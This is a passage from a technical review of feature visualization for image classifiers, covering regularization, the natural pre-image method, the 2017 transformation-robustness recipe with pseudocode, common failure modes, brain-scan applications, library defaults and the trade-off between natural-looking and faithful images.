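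- **Phases 1 to 3** run for 150 steps each, on canvases 227, 272 and 327 pixels wide. The smoothing becomes weaker and the step size falls from 11 to 6 to 1. The network sees only windows whose centres lie within a small square in the middle of the canvas.
- **Phase 4** sharpens the middle for 30 steps, using only the central 127 × 127 pixels of each 227 × 227 gradient.
- **Phase 5** runs for 10 steps with windows from anywhere on the canvas, to even out the sharpness. It still uses only the central part of each gradient.

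The falling step size is meant to keep the search on the object found in phase 1. In phases 4 and 5, each step changes only 31% of the pixels in the window, which leaves less room for new fragments.

The procedure produced images with far fewer repeated fragments than earlier methods did, although it does not guarantee a single object. Adding it to searches that started from averaged photographs did not substantially improve the results. Nguyen and colleagues thought the average might already supply enough of the layout, since ImageNet photographs usually show one centred object.

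The centre bias can hide repetition that the unit responds to. Some training photographs for "grocery store" show rows of fruit and vegetables, and a texture detector may respond best when its pattern fills the image. A single object in the middle of a centre-biased picture is therefore not evidence that the unit responds best to one object or to a central position.

### Later versions

Ghiasi and colleagues separated the effects of image size and position in 2022. They called gradual enlargement "zoom" and outward growth from a central patch "centering". Their "jay" image made without zoom showed the bird split at the edges, and their "Border terrier" image made without centering had most of its recognizable content scattered towards the edges. They found that the two techniques worked better together. These were single examples from a network trained to resist adversarial images, so they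 don't show how common the faults are.

Fort and Whitaker removed the fixed order by optimizing layers of all sizes, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, at the same time. With plain gradient steps, however, broad patterns still grow faster, because the sum of layers acts as a preconditioner. If every pixel has the same gradient g and the step size is η, the full-size layer changes each pixel by ηg. The 1 × 1 layer adds up the gradients of all 50,176 pixels and changes every pixel by 50,176ηg, before the function that limits pixel values is applied. For stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, the positive and negative gradients cancel in the 1 × 1 layer, so only the finer layers can build them. In an example they analysed, the power of the finished image fell with spatial frequency f as about 1/f², as it does in natural photographs.

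## Setting the weight of the constraints: the natural pre-image method

Every penalty, blur and decay has a strength that someone must choose. Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced most of this choice to a single number by putting all the terms on a common scale. Yosinski and colleagues instead made images with hundreds of random settings and picked the best settings by eye.

### Why the search should stay near photographs

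Training does little to determine how a classifier responds to images that no camera would produce, such as static. Mahendran and Vedaldi call networks essentially "unspecified" outside the domain of natural images used to train them. An optimized image outside this domain therefore reveals little about how the unit responds to photographs.

The pre-image of a value is the set of inputs that a function maps to it. Here the function maps an image x to Φ(x), the list of activations it produces in some layer, so the pre-image of a photograph's activations contains every image with the same list, including many that look like noise. A natural pre-image is a natural-looking member of that set. Mahendran and Vedaldi use the term more broadly, for any natural-looking image whose activations have a specified property, such as a high value for one unit. Nobody has a formula for the set of natural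 images, so they approximate it with a limit on pixel values and a penalty that favors smooth images.

It is somewhat too strong to call a network's responses to images unlike its training data "unspecified". When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an abstract picture from AlexNet's activations, every layer preserved distinctive features of it, although ImageNet has no class for such pictures. Engstrom and colleagues used a network trained to resist adversarial examples and reconstructed images without any penalty. The results consistently resembled the originals, even for classes absent from the training data and for structured random patterns. With an ordinary network, the same procedure matched the activations closely, but the image often still looked like the one the search had started from. This problem therefore depends on how a network was trained, and there is still a case for a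 constraint with ordinary classifiers. Mahendran and Vedaldi had suggested in 2016 that making a network's responses regular enough might avoid the problem.

### One objective for two tasks

Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image x that minimizes

N(x) + S(x) + C ℓ(x).

N is the sixth-power penalty on pixel values, S is the smoothness penalty with β = 2, and the loss ℓ measures how far the image is from having the desired property. The weight C multiplies the loss, so a large C means weak constraints.

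To reconstruct a photograph from its activations Φ₀, known as its code, they use

ℓ(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖².

The loss is 0 when the codes match and 1 when all the activations of x are zero. The search starts from noise, so everything it recovers about the photograph comes from the code. For activation maximization, the loss becomes

ℓ(x) = −a(x)/Z,

where a(x) is the unit's activation and Z is a scaling constant. Minimizing the objective is then the same as maximizing

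a(x) − (Z/C)(N(x) + S(x)),

so the penalty weight λ from the usual formula equals Z/C. The same framework also covers what Mahendran and Vedaldi call caricaturization, a relative of DeepDream that weights each activation by its value for the starting photograph.

### Putting the terms on one scale

Without scaling, the terms differ enormously in size. For an image of 227 × 227 pixels with typical contrast, the squared differences between neighbouring pixels add up to about 8 million and the sixth powers of the pixel values to about 10¹⁶, while the reconstruction loss is usually below 1. The weights would have to compensate for this disparity and would change with the size of the image.

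Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore divide each penalty by the number of pixels and by its typical value per pixel, so that N and S are both about 1 for a reasonable image. They report that this simple step makes a very significant difference, and that without it they had to tune the parameters carefully for each type of representation. Their standard settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight of the loss, C | 1 |
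| Exponent of the pixel-value penalty | 6 |
| Exponent of the smoothness penalty, β | 2 |
| Typical length of a pixel's colour vector, B | 80 |
| Hard limit on pixel values | 2B = 160 |
| Typical difference between neighbouring pixels | B/6.5, or about 12.3 |
| Iterations | 300 |

The initial step size also follows from B. Under the pixel-value penalty alone, a step size of B²/6, or about 1,067, would bring a typical pixel to zero in one step. The method starts with a hundredth of that.

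The common scale makes C easier to interpret. The two penalties of a typical photograph add up to about 2, and halving its contrast cuts S to a quarter and N to 1/64. With C = 1, lowering the reconstruction loss by 0.1 improves the objective by 0.1, so the optimization produces a fainter, smoother image at the expense of some accuracy. With C = 300, the same drop in the loss improves the objective by 30, and the penalties influence only those features of the image that hardly affect the match.

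Scaling the activation term was harder, because activations have very different ranges in different networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi found no value of Z that suited every architecture, so they set

Z = Mρ²,

where M is the unit's highest activation on the ImageNet validation photographs and ρ is the width in pixels of its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. If one unit reaches 100 on photographs and another in the same layer reaches 5, the penalties weigh 20 times as much against the first unit's activation. C can stay fixed partly because Z is adjusted to each unit.

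The factor ρ² is puzzling because it does not fit the stated aim of keeping the terms near 1. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, ρ is 163, so a unit that matches its highest activation on photographs contributes only 1/26,569 to the objective, while the penalties are still about 1. Anyone who reuses the formula with C = 1 should first check the size of each term in their own code.

### Choosing C by layer for reconstruction

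For reconstruction, Mahendran and Vedaldi raised C above 1 for the early layers of three classifiers: AlexNet, the similar but more densely sampled VGG-M, and the much deeper VGG-16.

| C | AlexNet and VGG-M | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Convolutional layers 1 to 3 | Convolutional layers 1 to 10 |
| 100 | Convolutional layer 4 | Convolutional layer 11 |
| 20 | Convolutional layer 5 | Convolutional layers 12 and 13 |
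| 1 | All later layers | All later layers |

A simplified case shows why depth matters. Suppose a photograph contains a pattern of strength u, and a layer records it with sensitivity s. If the penalty on a reconstructed pattern of strength z is z², the search minimizes

C s²(z − u)² + z²,

which gives z = u × Cs²/(Cs² + 1). With s = 1, the reconstruction keeps half of the pattern's strength at C = 1 and 99.7% at C = 300. With s = 0, the code contains no trace of the pattern, and the penalty removes it at any C without making the match worse. Early layers record nearly everything in the image, so strong penalties erase real detail. Deep layers discard much of the detail, and there the penalties mostly remove noise that the code does not rule out.

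### Tests of the reconstructions

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed the first 100 ImageNet validation photographs from each layer of AlexNet, which had not been trained on any of them. With a large enough C, the error stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers. A small C made reconstructions from early layers much less accurate but had little or no effect on those from deep layers.

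Mahendran and Vedaldi had found the same trend in 2014, when they varied the weight of the smoothness penalty instead of C. They divided each error by the average distance between the codes of different test photographs. The average errors, in percent, were:

| Layer of AlexNet | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Third convolution | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
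| Fifth convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| Class scores | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

Increasing the weight a hundredfold raises the error by about 31 percentage points in the first layer but only about 3 in the last.

To find out whether errors of this size matter, Mahendran and Vedaldi checked in 2016 whether AlexNet assigned each reconstruction to the same class as the original photograph. With C suited to the layer, the classes matched more than 80% of the time in most cases. Odd-looking reconstructions from deep layers also matched, so a matching class does not show that the image looks right to a person. They also repeated the search from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. Except at C = 1, the error varied little between starts, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. The differences between these images therefore reflect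 information the layer discards rather than failed searches.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also compared the reconstructions with the original photographs. They made a histogram of how sharply brightness and colour change from pixel to pixel in each image, and measured how much the reconstruction's histogram overlapped with the original's. Weak penalties gave the closest match for early layers and stronger penalties for intermediate layers, but the strength of the penalty made little difference for the deepest layers. The test is not fully independent of the method, because S directly penalizes the quantity in the histogram.

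Mahendran and Vedaldi also ran a small study with 13 people unfamiliar with this line of research, some of whom did not know computer vision at all. They used 25 photographs, four layers of AlexNet from early to last, and three penalty strengths: none, weak (C = 100) and strong (C = 1). In each trial, a participant saw two reconstructions of the same photograph from the same layer, made at different strengths, and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". The order of images and layers was random, and each person's first five votes did not count.

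At every layer, people found images made with some regularization easier to understand than images made with none. For very deep layers, they much preferred the strong setting. This agrees with the error measurements, in which strong penalties reduced accuracy only slightly at those depths. However, participants did not have to name what they saw, so they could have chosen an image because it seemed easy to understand, even if they misinterpreted it.

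The study compared three strengths of one kind of constraint, and even the best one may produce images that are far from natural. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that smoothness and range constraints helped people recognize images optimized to match AlexNet's activations, but that these images remained much less recognizable than photographs. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, replaced the smoothness penalty with an untrained convolutional network that generates the image, and adjusted that network's weights until the image produced the target code. In their published AlexNet example, this gave much clearer images than the smoothness penalty, which still gave noisy ones for the first two fully connected layers.

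Ulyanov and colleagues describe the smoothness penalty as a weak but relatively unbiased prior. Its simplicity also makes it easier to trace where a feature of the image came from. For example, some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions contained large green areas, which they attributed to the networks because the penalty treats all colour channels equally.

### Does this carry over to activation maximization?

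All these tests concern reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi published activation maximization images made with C = 1 but no comparable measurements for them, and there are reasons to doubt that the reconstruction results carry over directly.

In a reconstruction, the loss cannot fall below zero once the codes match, but an activation can keep rising. If M is the highest activation a unit reaches on photographs, an image that produces 2M improves the objective further, so C also affects how far the search goes beyond the range that photographs produce. The difference is greater in the linear case. Changing C in a reconstruction changes the balance between patterns that the layer records well and those it records poorly, whereas for a linear unit with only the smoothness penalty, it changes only the contrast.

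Activation maximization also constrains the image less than reconstruction from AlexNet's class scores, since it raises one number rather than matching 1,000. Strong penalties did the least harm in the layers that left the image least determined, so C = 1 is a plausible starting point for activation maximization. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this value even for first-layer units, although they used 300 to reconstruct images from the same layer. Their experiments included no human comparison of activation maximization images at different values of C, so the choice rests on analogy with reconstruction.

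Fixed settings did not give equally good pictures for every network either. VGG-16 produced tiny blobs and much more saturated colours than VGG-M for hidden units, but washed-out colours for class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed both effects to the network's lack of normalization layers, but they did not explain how one cause would produce opposite results or test their explanation by adding such layers. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that different architectures, especially those of different depths, often need different settings for the best results. Ghiasi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using augmentations.

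### Searching at random and judging by eye

Yosinski and colleagues chose their settings by trial rather than deriving them. They used four operators: decay, Gaussian blur, and two that set faint or unimportant pixels to zero. These have five adjustable numbers, because the blur has both a width and a frequency. Each operator helped somewhat on its own, but combinations worked better. They drew 300 combinations at random, looked at the resulting images, and chose four that complemented each other.

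Drawing settings at random works well when there are several of them. A regular grid of about 300 points would allow only three values for each of the five numbers (3⁵ = 243), whereas 300 random draws can cover many more values of each. If 1% of combinations work well, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The four chosen settings gave very different pictures of the "gorilla" class:

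| Decay per step | Blur width in pixels | Faintest pixels zeroed | Least important pixels zeroed | What the gorilla images show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | None | A sparse set of important regions |
| 0.3 | No blur | 20% | None | High-frequency patterns |
| 0.0001 | 1.0, every 4 steps | None | None | Lower-frequency patterns |
| 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | None | 90% | Probably sparse outlines |

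The last entry is an inference. Yosinski and colleagues mention that some of the four settings leave only sparse outlines, and this setting keeps only a tenth of the pixels each time it is applied.

Although they preferred the third setting, they recommended looking at all four together. The settings have different biases, so a shape that appears both with and without blur is unlikely to be a product of the blur, and one that remains when most pixels are blank probably matters to the unit. Because the rows look different even though the network and class are the same, someone who saw only one row could mistake the style of the regularizer for a property of the gorilla unit.

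### The danger of choosing what looks recognizable

Choosing settings by eye favours images that match what the viewer expects. Suppose a unit responds to dark fur of any kind, and each combination of settings has an independent 1% chance of arranging the fur into something like a gorilla's face. Among 300 combinations, there is a 95% chance that at least one produces such a face. A viewer looking for a gorilla would probably keep that image, which would wrongly suggest that the unit detects faces.

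This risk is limited when the regularizers are simple. Yosinski and colleagues point to images of beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels. A blur one pixel wide contains no information about beetles, so most of that structure must have come from the classifier. Hand-designed constraints are more likely to remove something the network responds to than to add an object.

The constraints can hide important facts about the network. In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that they could have set the smoothness weight by cross-validation, choosing the value with the lowest reconstruction error. They preferred to judge the images as well, because the method was meant to produce visually meaningful ones. For the class scores they chose a weight of 50, with an error of 8.5%, over a weight of 0.5, with an error of 5.3%. When they lowered the weight considerably, the reconstructions still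 matched the codes very accurately but barely resembled natural images. They concluded that the network responds to strongly unnatural images much as it does to photographs, which anyone who discarded unrecognizable results as badly tuned would have missed.

The choice of settings is especially likely to distort comparisons between networks. If a researcher tunes the settings for each network until its images look good, the tuning may hide a real difference, such as one network's greater reliance on fine texture. Using the same settings for both does not fully solve the problem, since they may suit one network better. Showing images from both networks across the same range of constraint strengths would at least make the effect of the choice visible.

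For a single network, a researcher can fix the settings before looking at the units of interest and then show those units without selection. Yosinski and colleagues did part of this by publishing one image for every channel of all five convolutional layers, made with the third setting. The examples in their main figures, however, are hand-picked and include recognizable wheels, eyes and faces. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the first few channels of each layer instead of choosing clear ones. Some of their patterns suggested objects or parts of objects, but most were hard to name. The two groups used different networks and constraints, so selection may not fully explain the difference in legibility.

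## A full recipe and how to recognise its failures

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* with one procedure, using the same settings for units throughout GoogLeNet. The procedure stores the image in an unusual form and transforms a copy of it at every step. The published settings include no smoothness penalty.

### The 2017 settings in order

The search runs Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam scales each gradient by the size of earlier ones, so each parameter moves by roughly 0.05 or less per step, and one learning rate can serve many layers. The drawback on raw pixels is that moving them all by similar amounts is close to following only the sign of the gradient, and such steps contain more high frequencies than the gradient itself.

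The 2017 procedure therefore adjusts waves instead of pixels. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and the procedure scales them so that all frequencies would have equal energy in typical images. This preconditioning makes broad patterns grow faster than fine ones. Colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training set and used it to define three uncorrelated colour coordinates. They could not tell whether the new coordinates regularize the search or only speed it up. The new coordinates reduced noise even with every other regularizer off, which suggests that they regularize. But ordinary gradient descent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, so it may only have been slower to reach the same result. Comparing the two searches at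 equal activation, instead of after equal numbers of steps, would help to separate these explanations.

Before each pass through the network, a copy of the image goes through six operations:

1. Add a border of 16 pixels on every side.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
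6. Crop the border away.

Olah and colleagues give a specific reason only for the border, which prevents edge artefacts. The border has to come first because the later operations bring in pixels from outside the image. A 5° rotation, for example, moves the corners of a 224-pixel image by about 14 pixels and, without the border, would leave empty wedges there.

The first shift suppresses patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. If it can move the image up to 16 pixels in either direction, it has 33 possible values along each axis, enough to cover every alignment of a grid with a stride of 32. Rescaling and rotation then weaken fine patterns that survive shifting. The order of these two steps hardly matters, because rescaling and rotating an image about the same centre gives the same result in either order, apart from small resampling errors. Each of the 55 combinations of scale and angle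 comes up about 47 times in a full run.

The second shift is harder to justify. Shifting an image and then rotating it is the same as rotating it and then shifting it in a slightly different direction, so the two shifts act almost like a single shift of up to 24 pixels. That is 8 pixels more than the width of the border, so whatever the software puts beyond the border can enter the picture. *Feature Visualization* reports no test of the procedure without the second shift.

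The final crop restores the original size, but it always cuts at the same positions in the frame. After a shift of 10 pixels to the right, it keeps 10 columns of border on the left and discards 10 columns of the image on the right. The outermost column of the image therefore reaches the network in only about half of the steps, so the unit influences the image's edges less than its middle.

### The loop in pseudocode

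The version below is for a channel. The sigmoid keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, f is the number of cycles across the image, and C is the matrix that turns the three uncorrelated coordinates back into red, green and blue.

```
function IMAGE(z):
    x ← inverse Fourier transform of z / max(f, 1)
    return sigmoid(C · x)

z ← small random numbers, one set per colour coordinate
repeat 2,560 times:
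    y ← IMAGE(z)
    y ← y with 16 grey pixels added on every side
    y ← y shifted by up to 16 pixels along each axis
    y ← y rescaled by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
    y ← y rotated by −5, −4, ..., 4 or 5 degrees
    y ← y shifted by up to 8 pixels along each axis
    y ← central part of y, at the size of IMAGE(z)
    a ← mean activation of the channel for y,
        after conversion to the network's input range
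    z ← z after one Adam step that raises a (rate 0.05)
return IMAGE(z) and its activation without transformations
```

Automatic differentiation carries the gradient back through the transformations to z. Images wider than about 600 pixels need a border wider than 16 pixels, because shrinking the padded image to 95% would remove more than a 16-pixel border adds.

If the complete loop gives a bad picture, it is hard to tell which part is at fault. It is easier to add the constraints one at a time, with the same unit and the same random start:

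1. Optimize raw pixels within the permitted range, with no transformations. The picture should be noisy, but the activation should rise well above its starting value. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the input range, the objective, the step size or the starting image, and more regularization is unlikely to fix it.
2. Switch to Fourier coefficients and uncorrelated colours.
3. Add the border and small shifts. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, found that 2 or 3 pixels already reduced the noise and made shapes clear.
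4. Widen the shifts, then add rescaling and rotation.
5. If fine noise remains, add a weak total-variation penalty or blur, and stop increasing it once the noise is gone.

The activation of the untransformed image is worth recording at each stage, because a sharp drop means the new constraint has removed something the unit responds to. What was removed may be noise or real detail.

### Symptoms and first remedies

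Several of the failures below come from *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022), in which Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter tried five spatial or brightness transformations and two smoothing filters on networks trained on brain scans. Another comes from Lucent's documentation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to change | Documented case |
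|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Nothing in the search opposes high frequencies | Use Fourier coefficients, then add small shifts | Natekar and colleagues, without regularization |
| Checkerboards | Strided convolutions and pooling | Widen the shifts to cover the layer's stride | Dai and colleagues, even with blur, shifts and rescaling |
| Saturated colour | Wrong input range, or a hard limit without a penalty | Check the range, then penalize extreme values | Mahendran and Vedaldi, without their sixth-power penalty |
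| Grey or empty image | The start is too uniform to give a useful gradient | Start from stronger noise | Lucent, with transformations off |
| Blurred blobs | Too much smoothing | Reduce the blur or penalty | Eitel and colleagues, with a switching bilateral filter |
| Repeated fragments | The objective rewards extra copies | For a channel, try a single neuron; for a class, work from coarse to fine | Nguyen and colleagues' ostrich heads |
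| Border artefacts | Transformations bring in empty pixels | Pad first, crop last, and transform only a copy | Eitel and colleagues, with rotation, shifts and resizing |
| Different image from each random start | Several local maxima, or a unit that responds to several things | Show several runs side by side | Erhan and colleagues' 20 × 20 patches |

A grey image can result from too little noise in the starting image. In Lucent's example, a GoogLeNet channel that gives a clear picture with the default settings gives plain grey when the transformations are off. The default start is nearly uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and stronger starting noise fixes this. Lucent's developers think the optimizer cannot find a better image close to the start. Eitel and colleagues also obtained some nearly uniform images, and suggested that the model might have more parameters than it needs. That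 explanation is worth considering only if a search from a stronger start also fails.

The steps may also be too small. Dai and colleagues' pseudocode scales every gradient to a length of 1 and takes 20 steps of size 0.1, so the gradient can move the image a distance of at most 2. For a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, that is a typical change of at most 0.018 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same settings, the limit is even lower for a larger image.

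The choice of border also affects the result, because a constant grey border meets the image along a straight line, which a line-detecting unit can respond to. Lucent can instead fill the border with a mirror image, repeated edge pixels or pixels from the opposite side. Mirroring removes the false edge, but it can introduce a different artefact by duplicating whatever lies near the boundary.

When different starts give different images, the variation may be informative. Olah and colleagues optimized several images of a unit together and added a diversity term to the objective. This term summarizes which channels of a layer are active together in each image and penalizes similarity between the summaries. One GoogLeNet unit seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because its image contained eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward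 curves, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. But the diversity term can also introduce unrelated content, including eyes, so a feature that appears in only one image is weak evidence about the unit.

### When the images are not photographs

Several parts of the recipe assume ordinary photographs. The colour matrix comes from photographs, and the border is grey because that is a neutral value for them. The background of a brain scan is nearly black, so a grey border would surround the brain with a frame that no scanner produces. Wide shifts would also hide a unit's dependence on position, which may be legitimate in brain scans. The scans that Eitel and colleagues used had already been warped to a common template, so a given position corresponds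 to roughly the same anatomy in every scan.

Eitel and colleagues could check their optimized images well because they knew what two of their networks had to detect. They added artificial lesions to about half of 136,080 brain slices. One set had soft circular lesions and the other had sharp squares, and a five-layer network learned each task with over 99% balanced accuracy. The optimized images showed round spots and honeycomb patterns for the first network and rectangles for the second. They therefore recovered the shape of the lesions, although the rectangles filled the whole image and varied in size. Some of this repetition is expected because the optimization maximized a whole channel.

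A third network classified the sex of 1,854 people from complete three-dimensional scans. It reached 92% balanced accuracy, but its images were blurry and Eitel and colleagues could not interpret them. They suspected that the network had learned less thoroughly because its data set was smaller and its task harder. The search was also much harder, since a scan contains 7.2 million values and a slice only 26,880, yet both searches ran for 200 steps. The network may also rely on many slight differences across the brain, which no single legible pattern would represent.

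Their comparison of regularizers is less useful as a guide to settings. They use "jitter" to mean random changes of brightness and "translation" to mean random shifts. They applied the transformations only at every 50th of 256 steps, so a run included about five of them, far too few to average over. The faults they describe, such as rotation marks at the edges, suggest that they transformed the stored image itself. If so, the last transformation, at step 250, left six steps to repair the damage. Their results therefore do not show that rotation or shifting would leave the same marks if applied to a fresh copy of the image at every step. They found that resizing made images sharper and that total-variation denoising smoothed more subtly than the switching bilateral filter, which replaces only pixels that stand out from their neighbours. They suspected that the dark background made the bilateral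 filter too strong.

Natekar and colleagues stayed closer to the usual procedure. They visualized filters in three networks that outline brain tumours, using shifts of about 8 pixels, rotations of about 10°, and penalties on total variation and the squared norm. The input has four channels, one for each type of scan, so a colour matrix from photographs could not be used. They instead added a "style" term that pulls the optimized image towards the average of the training scans.

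As the weight of this term increased, the images came closer to an ellipse resembling a brain. The average scan already has that shape, so the ellipse is weak evidence of what the filter detects. Shifting had the most pronounced effect of the constraints that Natekar and colleagues varied. Regularization produced distinct shapes and textures instead of repeating noise, but they said it was still unclear whether these shapes faithfully reflect what the filters detect. They thought radiologists would have to help judge which regularizers give medically useful images.

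Two of their printed formulas need correcting before reuse. The total-variation formula has no absolute values or squares, so differences along a row cancel and leave only the last pixel minus the first. The style term measures distance from the average scan but has a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, so it would push the image away from the average. The surrounding text makes clear that they intended the opposite.

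### Software in 2026

Lucent, for the PyTorch framework, is closest to the 2017 recipe, but it may no longer be maintained. Its documentation describes the project as under active development. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded Lucent's latest code change on 21 March 2025, but last checked in April of that year. The developer of a repaired copy says the original appears abandoned and no longer works with the default libraries in Colab, Google's online notebook service. The likely cause is newer versions of PyTorch and of Kornia, an image-processing library. New users will probably need older versions of both, or a repaired copy of Lucent.

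The main alternatives, Horama and Xplique, offer a newer method called MaCo. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. MaCo fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in natural images and searches only over phase, meaning how the waves line up. Horama, a small PyTorch library, provides MaCo and an ordinary Fourier search. Xplique is the same research group's TensorFlow library, and Horama's developers describe it as maintained. However, Xplique's page for version 1.4.0, *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, has a warning that some methods may fail with Keras 3 and a recommendation to use TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier. Xplique works with some PyTorch models, but its feature visualization works only with TensorFlow. Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* lists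 the defaults in the last column below.

| Setting | 2017 recipe | Lucent | Horama, Fourier search | Xplique, MaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,560 | 512 | 1,000 | 256 |
| Border in pixels | 16 | 12, grey | None | None |
| Shifts in pixels | Up to 16, then 8 | Up to 8, then 4 | Through random crops | Through random crops |
| Rescaling | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | Crops of 20–25% | Crops shrinking from 50% to 5% |
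| Crops per step | 1 | None | 6 | 32 |
| Rotation | Up to 5° | Up to 10° | None | None |
| Added noise | None | None | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Lucent's defaults therefore allow twice as much rotation and rescaling as the 2017 settings and run for a fifth as many steps. To reproduce the 2017 images, a user has to pass in the transformations and the number of steps.

Horama optimizes an image 1,000 pixels wide but shows the network only crops of about 200 to 250 pixels, so nothing in the search favours one complete object over several fragments. Xplique shrinks its crops from half the width of a 512-pixel image to about 26 pixels, so it works from coarse to fine without changing the image size. Horama's Fourier search suppresses fine detail more strongly than a 1/f scaling. With its default exponent of 1.5, an equal step changes a wave with one cycle 512 times as much as one with 64 cycles, compared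 with 64 times under 1/f.

By default, Horama assumes inputs from −2.5 to 2.5 and Xplique from −1 to 1, so a user who moves a model between the libraries has to set the range again. Xplique's guide to *Feature Visualization* recommends removing the final softmax before visualizing a class.

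## Choosing between a natural-looking image and a faithful one

Stronger constraints usually make an optimized image look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell which parts come from the unit. A visualization is faithful if its content comes from the unit rather than the constraints. By that standard, the noise from an unconstrained search is about as faithful as an image can be, but a viewer can learn almost nothing from it about how the unit responds to photographs.

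### From no constraint to real photographs

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods by how strongly they constrain the image. They range from unconstrained search to a search through existing photographs, with three families of regularizers in between.

| Method | What limits the image | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Nothing | Patterns that never occur in photographs |
| Frequency penalties | Smoothness | Loss of real edges and texture |
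| Transformation robustness | The response must survive small shifts, rotations and rescalings | Hiding a unit's dependence on exact position or angle |
| Learned prior | A model trained on real images | Content supplied by that model |
| Dataset examples | Only existing photographs count | Things that merely accompany what the unit detects |

The order is approximate because the strength of a constraint also depends on its settings. A very wide blur can remove more of what a unit responds to than a flexible image generator does.

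A weak prior is useful because it keeps correlations the unit does not use out of the image. For example, the GoogLeNet unit that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads mostly responded to fur texture. Most fur in photographs belongs to an animal, so a strong prior makes fur without an animal improbable and may add the rest of the dog.

Suppose the activation is 20 for an image full of fur and 19 for a picture of a dog, because the eyes and nose take up some of the space. Suppose also that the prior makes the dog 1,000 times as probable as the fur. The search maximizes a(x) + log p(x), and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the dog scores about 5.9 higher. A smoothness penalty might treat the two images about equally, and the fur would then score about 1 higher.

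The case for a strong prior is based on Mahendran and Vedaldi's argument for staying near natural images. A unit that responds to fur might respond even more strongly to a fine mesh of artificial lines. A picture of the mesh would be faithful, but a picture of fur would be more useful for predicting how the unit responds to photographs.

Dataset examples avoid artificial patterns. They can also show what excites a unit moderately, whereas optimization generally gives one extreme example. But features that often occur together in real scenes also occur together in photographs, and a dataset may not contain an image that would show whether a unit responds to fur or to dogs.

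### The same units under seven priors

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compare images of the same classes made with seven priors: a squared-norm penalty, Gaussian blur, a database of image patches, total variation, a centre bias, an averaged photograph as the starting image, and an image generator. They use CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, and again choose classes that earlier papers had illustrated.

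Images made with different priors differ greatly. With the squared norm, blur, patches or total variation, an image for "bell pepper" may show several scattered pieces of pepper. The centre bias and the averaged photograph improve the layout somewhat. The generator gives more natural colours and a more realistic overall structure, although Nguyen and colleagues call this a subjective judgement. Other settings, such as step sizes, also differ between the methods, so the prior may not explain every difference.

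The scattered pieces might suggest that the network recognizes peppers by local cues such as shiny green skin, while the generator's image might suggest that it has learned the shape of a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues consider the possibility that the network learned only local cues, but point out that a search over individual pixels can raise the activation simply by adding more pieces. The images are not enough to tell which is true. A better test would be to cut up photographs of peppers, rearrange the pieces and see whether the network still recognizes them.

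The generator, G, is a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, h, into an image. It learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in one of CaffeNet's fully connected layers, with additional training to make its output look realistic. The search adjusts h instead of the pixels and maximizes

a(G(h)) − R(h),

where R is a small squared-norm penalty on h. A 227 × 227 colour image has about 38 times as many numbers as h, so each change to h alters many pixels together, and the search can reach only images that the generator can draw.

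Nguyen and colleagues tested how far the generator overrides the network. They trained a CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the generator reproduced the false colours when they visualized this network. It could also draw blurry and cut-up images. A strong prior can therefore show unnatural content when the unit responds to it. In the colour test, the network's gradient pushed the image towards the false colours, against the prior. The fur unit is a harder case because it does not respond to heads either way, so its gradient does not stop the generator from adding one.

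The generator can also leave out an object that a viewer would expect. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches with no birds. They then digitally removed the bird from a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The optimized images had revealed that the network associated branches with birds, and the edited photograph confirmed it.

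Based on real photographs, one hidden unit appeared to detect television screens. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the generator's images that it also detects people on television. But screens in photographs often show people, so the generator may have added the people even if the unit doesn't respond to them. Measuring the unit's response to blank screens, and to people without screens, would show whether it detects both.

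### A database of patches

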